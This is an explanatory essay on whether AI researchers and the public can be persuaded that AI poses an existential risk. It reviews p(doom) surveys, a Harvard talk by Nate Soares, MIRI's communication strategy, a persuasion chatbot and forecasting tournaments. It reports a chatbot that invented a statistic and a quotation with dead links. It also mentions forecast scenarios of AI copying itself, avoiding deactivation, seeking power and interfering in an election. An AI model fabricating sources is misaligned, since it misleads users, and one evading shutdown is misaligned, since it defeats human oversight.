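# Can people be persuaded that AI is a catastrophic risk? The evidence on changing the minds of AI researchers and the public

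## What people are asked to believe, and how a change of mind is measured

Existential risk from AI is the chance that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Some people who build and study AI think this chance is large enough to need urgent attention, and for more than a decade they have tried to persuade others through books, talks, essays and open letters. Many of their colleagues remain unconvinced. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and AI specialists who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

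The best-known public expression of the worry is a one-sentence statement from 2023, according to which reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", like preventing nuclear war and pandemics. The signatories listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Pollsters have since put the same sentence to American voters and to Harvard undergraduates, and Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put it to the audience of a talk. Signing it commits a person to rather little, because it gives no probability and doesn't describe how extinction would happen. People who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 90% can both honestly sign it.

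### Two claims that travel together

People who warn about AI usually join a claim about how developers make these systems to a claim about what the systems might do.

Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, such as "if the account is empty, refuse the payment." When the program misbehaves, somebody can look for the faulty line. Deep learning, the method behind chatbots and most other modern AI, instead starts with a neural network, which is a long series of simple calculations whose results depend on millions to trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train a language model, developers give the network a stretch of text and have it predict the next word. The weights start out random, so the early predictions are nonsense. After each prediction, an automatic procedure calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have made the right word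 more likely, and adjusts the weight accordingly. Once this has been repeated over a vast amount of text, the network can translate, write code and hold a conversation. Developers then usually train it further on which answers people prefer. Nobody wrote rules for any of those skills. They depend on the weights acting together, and reading the weights would not show how.

The companies that build AI models cannot fully explain how they work, and they say so openly. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says the company does not understand how its models do most of what they do. Both pieces introduce interpretability research, which tries to work out what the numbers inside a trained network represent and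 do. This research has made some progress, so it is too strong to say that nobody understands the models at all.

The claim that more capable systems could cause a catastrophe is much more contested, and it doesn't follow from the claim about training. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list from the research group AI Impacts, includes poor understanding as one premise of one argument. That argument works only if poorly understood systems also go wrong more often and are powerful enough for their failures to be catastrophic. Another argument on the list, that AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies, doesn't depend on the training claim. People can accept either claim and reject the other, so wide agreement in a poll that AI is a "black box" doesn't show that respondents expect a disaster.

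Members of the public may never have heard how AI models are trained. People who build or study AI already know this from their work, so nearly all the argument with them is about catastrophe. There are roughly three views on how to persuade either group. Some people think most listeners will agree once they hear the case explained plainly. Others think argument rarely resolves a deep disagreement, even between well-informed people who debate at length. Still others think extinction is the wrong place to start, because nearer-term harms move people more.

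### Five things that might change

All three camps can point to data, partly because "changing someone's mind" covers several different outcomes. A study of a warning about AI might record whether a person

- understands the argument
- finds it compelling
- gives a higher probability of catastrophe, often called p(doom)
- gives the problem a higher priority against other problems
- does something about it, such as changing jobs, giving money or writing to a politician.

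People can find an argument compelling without raising their p(doom). AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* polled members of the American public. It asked for their p(doom), showed each of them one argument, asked whether they understood it and how compelling they found it on a scale of 1 to 5, and then asked for their p(doom) again. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and lowered their p(doom) from 26% to 0%. One of the eleven texts was a dummy, which argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third highest for how compelling people found it and third lowest for how much it raised p(doom).

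AI Impacts calls the poll small and scrappy, and some of the gap between the outcomes surely comes from people clicking without much thought. But the outcomes can also differ for sensible reasons. Someone who already says 40% because of a particular argument can find it excellent when they hear it again and have no reason to change that estimate.

How likely people think an AI catastrophe is can also differ from how much priority they think it deserves. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and distinguished technical objections (we can always switch the system off) from objections about priority (it is too far away to worry about). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers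 should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. These figures add up to 119%, so at least about 19% of the experts must have agreed with both statements.

It is easier to agree that a listed problem should be a global priority than to name the problem unprompted. Naming it unprompted is closer to a measure of salience, meaning how much an issue matters to someone compared with other issues. About 70% of American voters agreed with the 2023 statement when YouGov showed it to them, but Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, cites a survey in which about 7% of American respondents mentioned AI when asked an open question about threats. Action is even harder to observe. Kestin and Soares asked their audience about probability, confidence and priority, but did not track what the audience did afterwards.

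### What a stated probability is worth

Most of the studies lean on p(doom), which looks like the most exact of the five outcomes. It has at least two weaknesses.

The same probability estimate can rest on very different evidence. Lohn (2026) illustrates this in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star. But you know only that at least one face in six has a star, and as many as four could, since you have ruled out only two. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 represents your ignorance, which the single figure of 1/3 does not show.

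Two experts can both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% while having very different amounts of evidence. One may have weighed a lot of evidence and found a quarter of it for catastrophe and three quarters against. The other may have 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance, which gives the same ratio of one to three. A good new argument should shift the second expert's estimate a long way and the first's hardly at all. Asking people how confident they are, as Kestin and Soares did, helps a little to distinguish the two.

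The other weakness is the answer format, which can change people's answers enormously. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, describes asking several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2%. The researchers then showed the same people eight or ten unlikely events with their true odds and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller. The second answer isn't necessarily truer, because when the researchers later cut the lowest odds from the list, several respondents picked whatever was now the lowest. Many people seem to have no number in mind and make one up from what they are shown. Karger also recalls Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade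 Commission, describing herself as an optimist about AI and giving an estimate of "maybe like 15%".

The answer format and the event described in the question also affect the probabilities people give. AI Impacts collected answers by slider, by text box and by buttons showing ranges, and people gave substantially lower probabilities with the buttons, two of which covered 0% to 5%. With the slider, people's answers moved more in both directions between the first and second time they were asked, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024), which reports the 2023 survey of AI researchers, used three wordings: one about AI advances in general, one about human inability to control AI, and one with a limit of 100 years. Kestin and Soares borrowed the general wording and told people to assume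 that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, which probably pushed answers up. Comparing p(doom) across studies is therefore unreliable, but changes within one study that keeps the same wording and format are more trustworthy.

### Separating the message from everything else

The simplest way to measure a change is a pre–post study, in which the same people answer the same question before and after they see a message. Kestin and Soares ran one at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, followed by the audience. Respondents chose among seven ranges of probability. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the mean rose by only 6 points, from 50.5%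 to 56.9%, and 61% of the 89 people who answered both times stayed in the same range. Ranges can distort individual changes, because a move from 59% to 61% counts as 20 points while a move from 41% to 59% counts as no change.

A larger problem is that people's answers change even when the message has no effect. Researchers can correct for this with a control group, which gets an irrelevant message or none. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a researcher splits 2,000 people at random into two equal groups. One group reads a warning about AI, and its average p(doom) rises from 20% to 26%. The other reads an article about bird migration, and its average rises from 20% to 23%. The article has nothing to do with AI, so something else must have caused that 3-point rise. Perhaps the first question set people thinking, or they guessed that the researcher hoped for a higher number. The same thing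 presumably affected the people who read the warning, so the warning itself accounts for (26 − 20) − (23 − 20) = 3 points. Without a control group, the study would have reported 6.

The subtraction is valid because readers are assigned to groups at random. According to EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, differences between randomly assigned groups reflect the treatment plus some random noise. That noise can be large. If individual changes in the invented example have a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error on the 3-point difference is about 1.3 points with 1,000 readers in each group. With 100 in each group it is about 4 points, so the whole difference could be due to chance.

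Kestin and Soares had no control group. A fair one might have been the audience at a talk about another science book, answering the same questions about AI before and after. Without one, nobody can say how much of the 6-point change came from the arguments.

A demand effect occurs when participants guess what the researcher wants and answer accordingly. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review the evidence and conclude that the danger is limited and that good design normally deals with it. Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand effects in survey experiments*, looked for these effects in five designs with more than 12,000 participants and argue that online survey experiments are robust to them. This evidence is less reassuring for a lecture hall than for anonymous online surveys, because the speaker who wants the audience to agree is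 standing in front of them. Kestin and Soares list social pressure among their study's limitations.

The choice of control text matters here. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes a 2016 experiment in which the blogger Scott Alexander had his readers read either one of four essays on AI risk or an essay on whether we live in a simulation. He asked only about half of them a question beforehand, so that the rest would have no earlier number to raise, and both halves changed in the same way. A commenter objected that readers might still be agreeing out of politeness with an essay that was plainly trying to persuade them. The simulation essay could not rule this out, because it made no argument about AI that readers could politely agree with. AI Impacts' text about music is a better control for this, because AI Impacts introduced it, like the real arguments, as a reason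 to think that AI might threaten humanity.

Asking people the same question before and after a treatment seems to reduce the measured effect, although researchers have worried that the first question tips people off and inflates it. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) describes six political experiments on three samples, 13,163 people in all, that randomly varied whether respondents answered once or twice. In 16 of the 18 comparisons, the measured effect was smaller when people answered twice, perhaps because they like to seem consistent. The reduction was modest on average, and asking twice gives much more precise estimates, so Jordan and colleagues recommend it for most purposes. The experiments covered topics such as foreign aid and drug imports, on which people may have firmer opinions than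 they do on extinction.

A control text does not correct for bias from people choosing whether to take part. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched respondents at Harvard already agreed with the 2023 statement, so agreement on that question could hardly rise. Only about half of the roughly 180 people in the hall completed both surveys. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Of the 111 who took part, 87 got past the reading to the final third of the survey. People who quit halfway through a text about AI risk may well be the ones it annoyed, in which case the average among those who remain overstates its appeal.

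The measured change can also depend on when people are asked again. Alexander's readers became more concerned by half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two-thirds of that effect remained when they answered again a month later. The Harvard audience gave its second set of answers as the event ended.

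## The view that plain argument convinces most listeners

Nate Soares thinks that people who fear an AI catastrophe too often hide what they fear, and that most listeners would take the danger seriously if someone stated it plainly. He argued this in a mid-2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, shortly before he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect everyone on Earth to die if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans) with anything like today's techniques and understanding. Soares has not softened his view of the danger since then. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that he has stopped saving for retirement and thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

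Both men work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. According to a fundraising appeal from MIRI (2025), it concentrated on technical research until about 2022 and has since turned to warning the public. It wants governments to halt development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. The blogger Scott Alexander recalls in his *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that, when he was giving out grants for AI safety, he asked MIRI why he should fund it rather than groups with more famous supporters, and the answer was "moral clarity".

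### Why hedging might cost credibility

Soares thinks that people who believe AI will probably kill everyone make a bad mistake when they decide extinction sounds too strange for a politician and talk about terrorists making biological weapons with a chatbot instead. In the discussion below the LessWrong copy of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he points out that even if the meeting goes well, they have spent it on a problem other than the one they most fear. If they return next year to say that everyone is going to die, the politician may wonder why they didn't mention it before. Soares also thinks people can often tell when a speaker is holding something back.

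Soares's main example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say outright that AI might cause human extinction, and to propose rules strong enough to match. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters, a friend of his, concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a milder one might have become law. Soares concluded that the message had been too weak. National politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were describing AI rules as a burden on an ordinary industry, or as a favour to its biggest companies. He thinks the bill gave them no reason to see it differently, because people who expected everybody to die would not ask for an annual report.

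That is a fair point about how the size of a remedy signals the size of a problem, but Soares admits that a single veto is consistent with both readings. He also recalls telling the drafters that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. So even on his account, a message that is good at changing minds can make a particular law harder to pass.

MIRI had already chosen bluntness as a policy. Its communications manager wrote MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy* after a year of hearing that the institute should be more diplomatic. The manager replied that plenty of other organisations were already being diplomatic, that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private, and that audiences were tired of political performance and knew when someone was manipulating them. The manager's main reason was that MIRI was asking for something so drastic that a watered-down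 account of the danger could not justify it. This last reason is the most convincing, but it depends on how drastic the request is. A group that only wants better safety reports has much less need to bring up extinction.

People can speak plainly without sounding certain. Soares is talking about what people say rather than how they say it, and he is happy for them to tell a senator politely that the senator need not agree. In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, a former English teacher called Mitch lists rules that MIRI's writers try to follow, including expressing uncertainty and sounding exactly as alarmed as the situation warrants. One commenter replied that saying "if we build it we all die" means claiming more than experts collectively know, and invites mockery for overconfidence. The commenter thought a 50% chance of everyone dying would alarm people enough. A MIRI employee,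 speaking personally, answered that MIRI gives its own opinion and has never claimed to report a consensus.

The disagreement matters because candid speakers will say different things if they disagree about the risk. A speaker who puts the risk at 90% can say that the companies should stop. Another commenter on Soares's essay, who put the risk at about 25%, said he could not honestly say that without specifying what kind of stop he wanted, because some kinds might make things worse. If audiences respond well to Soares, that is weak evidence of how they would respond to a candid speaker who is less sure.

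### Whether listeners already half agree

Proponents of this view also argue that listeners are closer to agreement than speakers imagine. Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern any of them raised was that future AIs might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, with the trouble starting in perhaps three years. Soares suspects that advocates often mistake their discomfort at saying something odd for evidence that listeners would react badly. They may then say it with embarrassment, get a poor reaction, and take this as confirmation.

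This is plausible, but it makes the view hard to refute, since a believer can always blame a failed conversation on a lack of courage.

Soares's best evidence is the response to advance copies of the book. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People they could reach through a friend of a friend, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, also responded well. Soares acknowledges that the responses were filtered. Famous people who received cold emails mostly didn't answer, and most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. He also counts a reaction as positive if it goes roughly as far as "this is an important issue that people should be discussing", which is a much weaker claim than the book's title makes. Still, strong praise from five of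 the seven professionals is surprising for a book that predicts the death of everyone on Earth.

The book reached number 7 on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI reported that journalists were often polarised, with some calling it a must-read and others dismissing it. Several members of Congress told the institute that the book had influenced their thinking, although in mid-2025 none of those who had praised it privately would do so in public. At the end of that year, MIRI still thought it was too early to judge the book's effect confidently. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), Yudkowsky's 2023 opinion piece for *TIME* was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing. This attention doesn't show that readers were persuaded, since people also read things they find outrageous.

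PauseAI, a MIRI ally that campaigns for a pause in AI development, doesn't think the public is already half convinced. Its guide *Psychology of x-risk* warns that most people first react with ridicule, denial and disbelief, and that fear often comes only after long thought. PauseAI and Soares are both generalising from conversations they have had or heard about, and they may be talking to different people. For example, an official who accepts a dinner invitation from AI safety advocates has probably thought about the subject before.

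The effect of candour is also hard to separate from the effect of better AI. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in reply to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because the systems had improved. Soares answered that congressional staff were already receptive in the summer of 2023, and that blunt advocates had been presenting arguments and demonstrations to politicians ever since. In autumn 2026 MIRI announced on its updates page that "the global conversation on AI has begun", and mentioned a resignation from Anthropic, calls by the heads of AI companies for a slowdown, and a series of incidents with rogue AI systems.

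MIRI has also broadened its message a little. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) describes a new daily news channel that covers jobs, privacy and other subjects besides extinction, in the hope that readers who aren't yet worried about extinction will go on to read about it too. The same update told supporters that a talk by Soares at Harvard had "made waves, according to a survey". That survey is the closest thing to a direct test of the blunt approach.

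### The Harvard talk

Soares spoke on 11 March 2026 in a public series that Harvard's science division and library run with the Harvard Book Store. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, had gathered objections from colleagues and from people in AI safety, and put them to Soares after the talk. One was that chatbots learn from human writing, so they may be better able to understand human values than earlier kinds of AI. The audience therefore heard opposing arguments, though from a moderator rather than a committed opponent.

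Before the talk, 129 people answered the survey, and Kestin and Soares could match 89 of them to a second set of answers. Among those 89, the median estimate rose by one answer range and the mean by about 6 points. Most people gave the same estimate both times, but 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered theirs. The share who strongly agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction rose from 73% to 85%.

The median makes the change look bigger than it was. It is the 45th of the 89 answers when they are put in order, so it can jump a whole range when a few people near the middle change their minds. The share who put the chance at 40% or higher rose from 57% to 65%, an increase of about seven people.

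Taken literally, the view doesn't hold for this talk, which didn't move most of its listeners. Soares could fairly reply that many hardly needed moving, since more than half arrived thinking the chance was at least 40%. The newcomers are more interesting. Kestin and Soares asked people how much they had heard about the subject before that day, and the answers correlate closely with how far they moved. The table gives numbers of people and omits the one person who had heard nothing.

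| Heard before the event | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

Of those who had heard a little, 60% raised their estimate. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered it. Two people are too few to show that experts react against the argument, because if two people changed their estimates at random, both would lower them one time in four.

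All the groups started with about the same estimates, but by the end the newcomers were more worried than the people who had read a great deal. If the argument worked on first hearing and well-read people had already taken it into account, they should have started with higher estimates than the newcomers. The effect of a first hearing may fade, people who keep reading may come across good counterarguments, or newcomers who attend a talk about human extinction may be unusually worried to begin with. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Participants also reported their familiarity only at the end, when those impressed by the talk might have looked back and decided that they had known very little.

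Chance is an unlikely explanation for the overall rise. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. Kestin and Soares calculate that this result is 3,734 times more likely if each change had a 29 in 35 chance of being upward, the share they observed, than if it had an even chance. But a pressure that pushes everyone the same way, such as politeness to the speaker, would produce an equally large ratio.

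People also became more confident in their estimates, and those whose estimates rose tended to gain more confidence. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that minds really changed. It may be, but a good performance could raise both numbers even if the arguments had little effect. Soares also helped assess his own talk. He and Kestin are open about the paper's limitations, but a repeat by people with no stake in the result would be stronger evidence.

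The study counts against the common fear that blunt arguments will put listeners off. MIRI's advisers had warned it against sounding too strange. This audience heard about as stark a version of the argument as exists, and only 6 of the 89 came away less worried. None of those 6 were from the group who had heard only a little before.

Even this result depends on who answered the second survey. Another 40 people completed the first survey but have no matching second one. Some may have had reasons unrelated to the talk, but people who disliked it would also have been more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey. If half of those 40 had lowered their estimates and the rest had kept theirs the same, there would have been 26 decreases and 29 increases. That is a pessimistic guess with no particular support in the data, but it shows how much the missing answers could change the result.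 The safest conclusion is that a blunt talk can hold the attention of people who choose to attend it, and probably makes some newcomers more worried, at least for the evening.

### A chatbot that argues the case

In conversation, unlike in a talk, you can find out why a particular person disagrees and answer their objection. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, has done this for some time with people ranging from Uber drivers to parliamentary staff. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (Samin, 2025) presents a chatbot that he and his colleagues built to do the same. ("X-risk-pilling" is slang for convincing someone that the existential risk is real.) Users enter their age, their profession and why they think AI won't kill everyone, and the chatbot replies to that objection. Samin considers about a third of its responses basically perfect.

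People who rely on plain argument hope that true arguments have an advantage. *How to talk to people about AI threat*, a guide on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who warn about AI can win only by being right and showing it, because their opponents have far more money and would win a contest of misleading arguments.

After each message the chatbot asks how helpful it was, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". When Samin announced the project he had 24 ratings, with a median of 5 and a mean of 4.46, apparently out of 10. These ratings are hard to interpret because the scale mixes helpfulness with persuasion. Someone who already agrees may find a message very helpful but can't truthfully choose the top rating. At least one user gave a zero and explained that they were already convinced. Conversely, Samin noticed that some AI safety researchers had left positive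 ratings, although the chatbot presumably hadn't changed their minds.

He worried mainly about selection, because people who rate a message may differ from those who close the page. The ratings also varied with where users came from. In the LessWrong discussion of *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, the chatbot's makers report that most of the zeros seemed to come from people who were already convinced or belonged to the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. Users who arrived through advertisements gave the same median and a noticeably higher mean. This is mildly encouraging, because the chatbot is intended for strangers, but these users also chose whether to rate, so the same doubt applies to them.

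Another LessWrong reader suggested asking users an open question before and after the conversation, such as which events might cause human extinction in the next century, and counting how many added AI to their list. The makers liked the idea. This method would measure a change of mind much more directly than a rating does, though it would still need a comparison group.

It is also unclear what persuaded the people who changed their minds. One user showed that the chatbot had invented a statistic and a quotation from a real paper, with links that led nowhere, and called it a "lying propaganda bot". Samin replied that the page warns about false links, that such questions come up rarely, and that most conversations are about the arguments. Another user asked whether the same method could persuade people that vaccines are dangerous. Samin said the method depends on being right, yet he keeps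 the chatbot's instructions private, partly because he fears someone could alter them to argue for anything.

One LessWrong reader wondered whether chatbots would do even better at persuading people that AI is no great risk. Nobody in the discussion had tried it. If such a chatbot earned similar ratings, the ratings would be evidence that chatbots are persuasive, but little evidence of how strong the case for worrying is.

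## The view that argument rarely closes deep disagreements

At Harvard, people who had heard a little about AI risk changed their views much more than people who had read a great deal about it. That fits the view that people who have thought about the subject for a while disagree because they make different assumptions about how the world works, and that debate hardly changes those assumptions. The best evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which has twice asked people who disagree about AI to argue at length and recorded how much their views changed.

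### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Some were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. The rest were superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions. Participants estimated the chances of various disasters, explained their reasoning to one another, and had incentives to share their most persuasive arguments.

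*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters discussed the risks for four months without either side materially changing the other's views. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The experts were also more pessimistic about nuclear war and pandemics, but the gap was much smaller. Scott Alexander points out in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that the two groups gave similar answers where there was clear past data and disagreed about things that had never happened.

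He also doubted that the tournament was a fair test. Many participants had barely encountered the case for AI risk before, and they discussed it alongside a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with. Another participant noticed that team discussions went quiet as the months passed. The participants may have kept their views because they had not engaged properly with the arguments.

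### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute designed its next study partly to answer these objections. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would settle the matter. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

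Every participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. They argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each of them had a call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read a series of essays making the case for concern, and most of them questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

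After all this, the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell.

Even that fifth had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because politicians and the public had started taking AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned learning something relevant, about how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Five sceptics raised their estimates, not counting one who only corrected a typing error, and four lowered theirs. The sceptics' mean fell slightly.

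Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lack of movement: the participants might not have understood each other, or they might have disagreed about what would happen by 2030, about what would happen in the longer run, or about matters much broader than AI.

### Whether they understood each other

At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants gave much the same sceptical arguments as the sceptics did: many separate things would have to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the arguments for doom are theoretical. The sceptics also knew that their opponents worried about fast progress, unsolved technical problems and careless companies.

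The sceptics' version of the concerned case included nothing like the first claim on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. A reader noticed this in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The omission is awkward because the claim is close to the centre of the disagreement.

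Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding as the cause of the disagreement "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because the researchers themselves judged how well the summaries matched, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them. Still, it is no longer plausible that the sceptics simply hadn't heard the case.

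### Why one of the best cruxes closes about 5% of the gap

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind on a larger question. If the two groups disagreed mainly about the next few years, there should be some event by 2030 that would make their views converge. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 candidate cruxes, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions.

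For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the p(doom) they would hold if it were. The researchers then calculated the p(doom) they would hold if the answer were no. This works because a consistent person's present estimate must equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. For example, if someone puts catastrophe at 20%, sees a 35% chance of a yes, and would rise to 28% after a yes, their estimate must fall to about 15.7% after a no, because 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 ≈ 20.

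The crux that did the most to bring the groups together was whether METR (an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The table shows the middle-ranking pair's answers, under the aliases that Rosenberg and colleagues gave them.

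| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(doom) now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| p(doom) if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| p(doom) if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance of yes | 15% | 31.5% | |

Blake and Yael disagree about how likely the answer is to be yes, so Rosenberg and colleagues combined their two estimates into one of about 22%. The expected gap between Blake and Yael once the answer is known is then about 21.7 points (0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2), one point less than now. The researchers measure the change on a logarithmic scale because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. On that scale, resolving the crux is expected to remove 5.35% of the disagreement.

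A yes would widen the gap between Blake's and Yael's estimates in percentage points, because Yael's would rise far more than Blake's. Their estimates converge on average only because a no is more likely, and years without bad news would lower Yael's a little. The typical sceptic would react to a yes more strongly than Blake, raising their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but gave a yes only a 1% chance.

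This is partly arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already contributes the full 0.1%. Very confident people must therefore expect their estimates to stay roughly the same. So a low score for a crux shows only that the sceptics don't expect to see evidence that would change their minds, and they may still be open to it.

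The 5% figure also describes only one question and one pair, so it is not a limit on how much disagreement events could remove. For another pair, the METR question would remove 23%. Nobody estimated the effect of several cruxes coming true together, as would happen in a really alarming decade.

People may also be bad at predicting what will change their minds. Few concerned participants expected new policies to affect their estimates much, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because politicians had begun to pay attention. The concerned participants also estimated p(doom) on the condition that AI systems kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents. Their median was 37% after ten minutes' thought, which was higher than where they had started. After about an hour on a version of the same question, it was 17%, which was lower than where they had started,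 so this measure is rough.

The cruxes are more useful for showing what would persuade each side. Six questions wouldn't change the typical member's estimate in either group, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require testing of AI systems. For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned participants would lower their estimate of the risk to 6% if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their own estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question wouldn't change their estimates at all. One explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

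In 2023, the sceptics cared more about demonstrations than further theory. Such demonstrations included an AI interfering in an election by itself, or a developer having to shut down a system that was seeking power. If such events have since happened and changed any sceptics' minds, that would be evidence of the effect of events, not of argument.

### The agreement over a thousand years

The two groups agreed much more about the long run than their estimates for 2100 suggest. The sceptics saw a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. At one participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, a halving of the population, or average human well-being below 4 out of 10. These are the median answers.

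| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| The whole thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The periods don't add up to the totals because each figure is a separate median.)

A large part of the disagreement is about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought that some hard-to-automate tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems. Some expected AI to stay more like a tool than an agent, and AI researchers are also divided on this.

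The groups still disagree about the worst outcomes, and the wider question also covers ones far milder than extinction. The median forecasts that AI will deliberately wipe out humanity by 2100 were 12% and 0.02%. The medians for AI killing more than 60% of people within a five-year period this century were 32% and 1%, so the disagreement isn't only about whether a few people would survive. Nobody has a track record of forecasting the year 3023, and two groups with so little evidence might well settle on figures as close as 30% and 40% even without agreeing.

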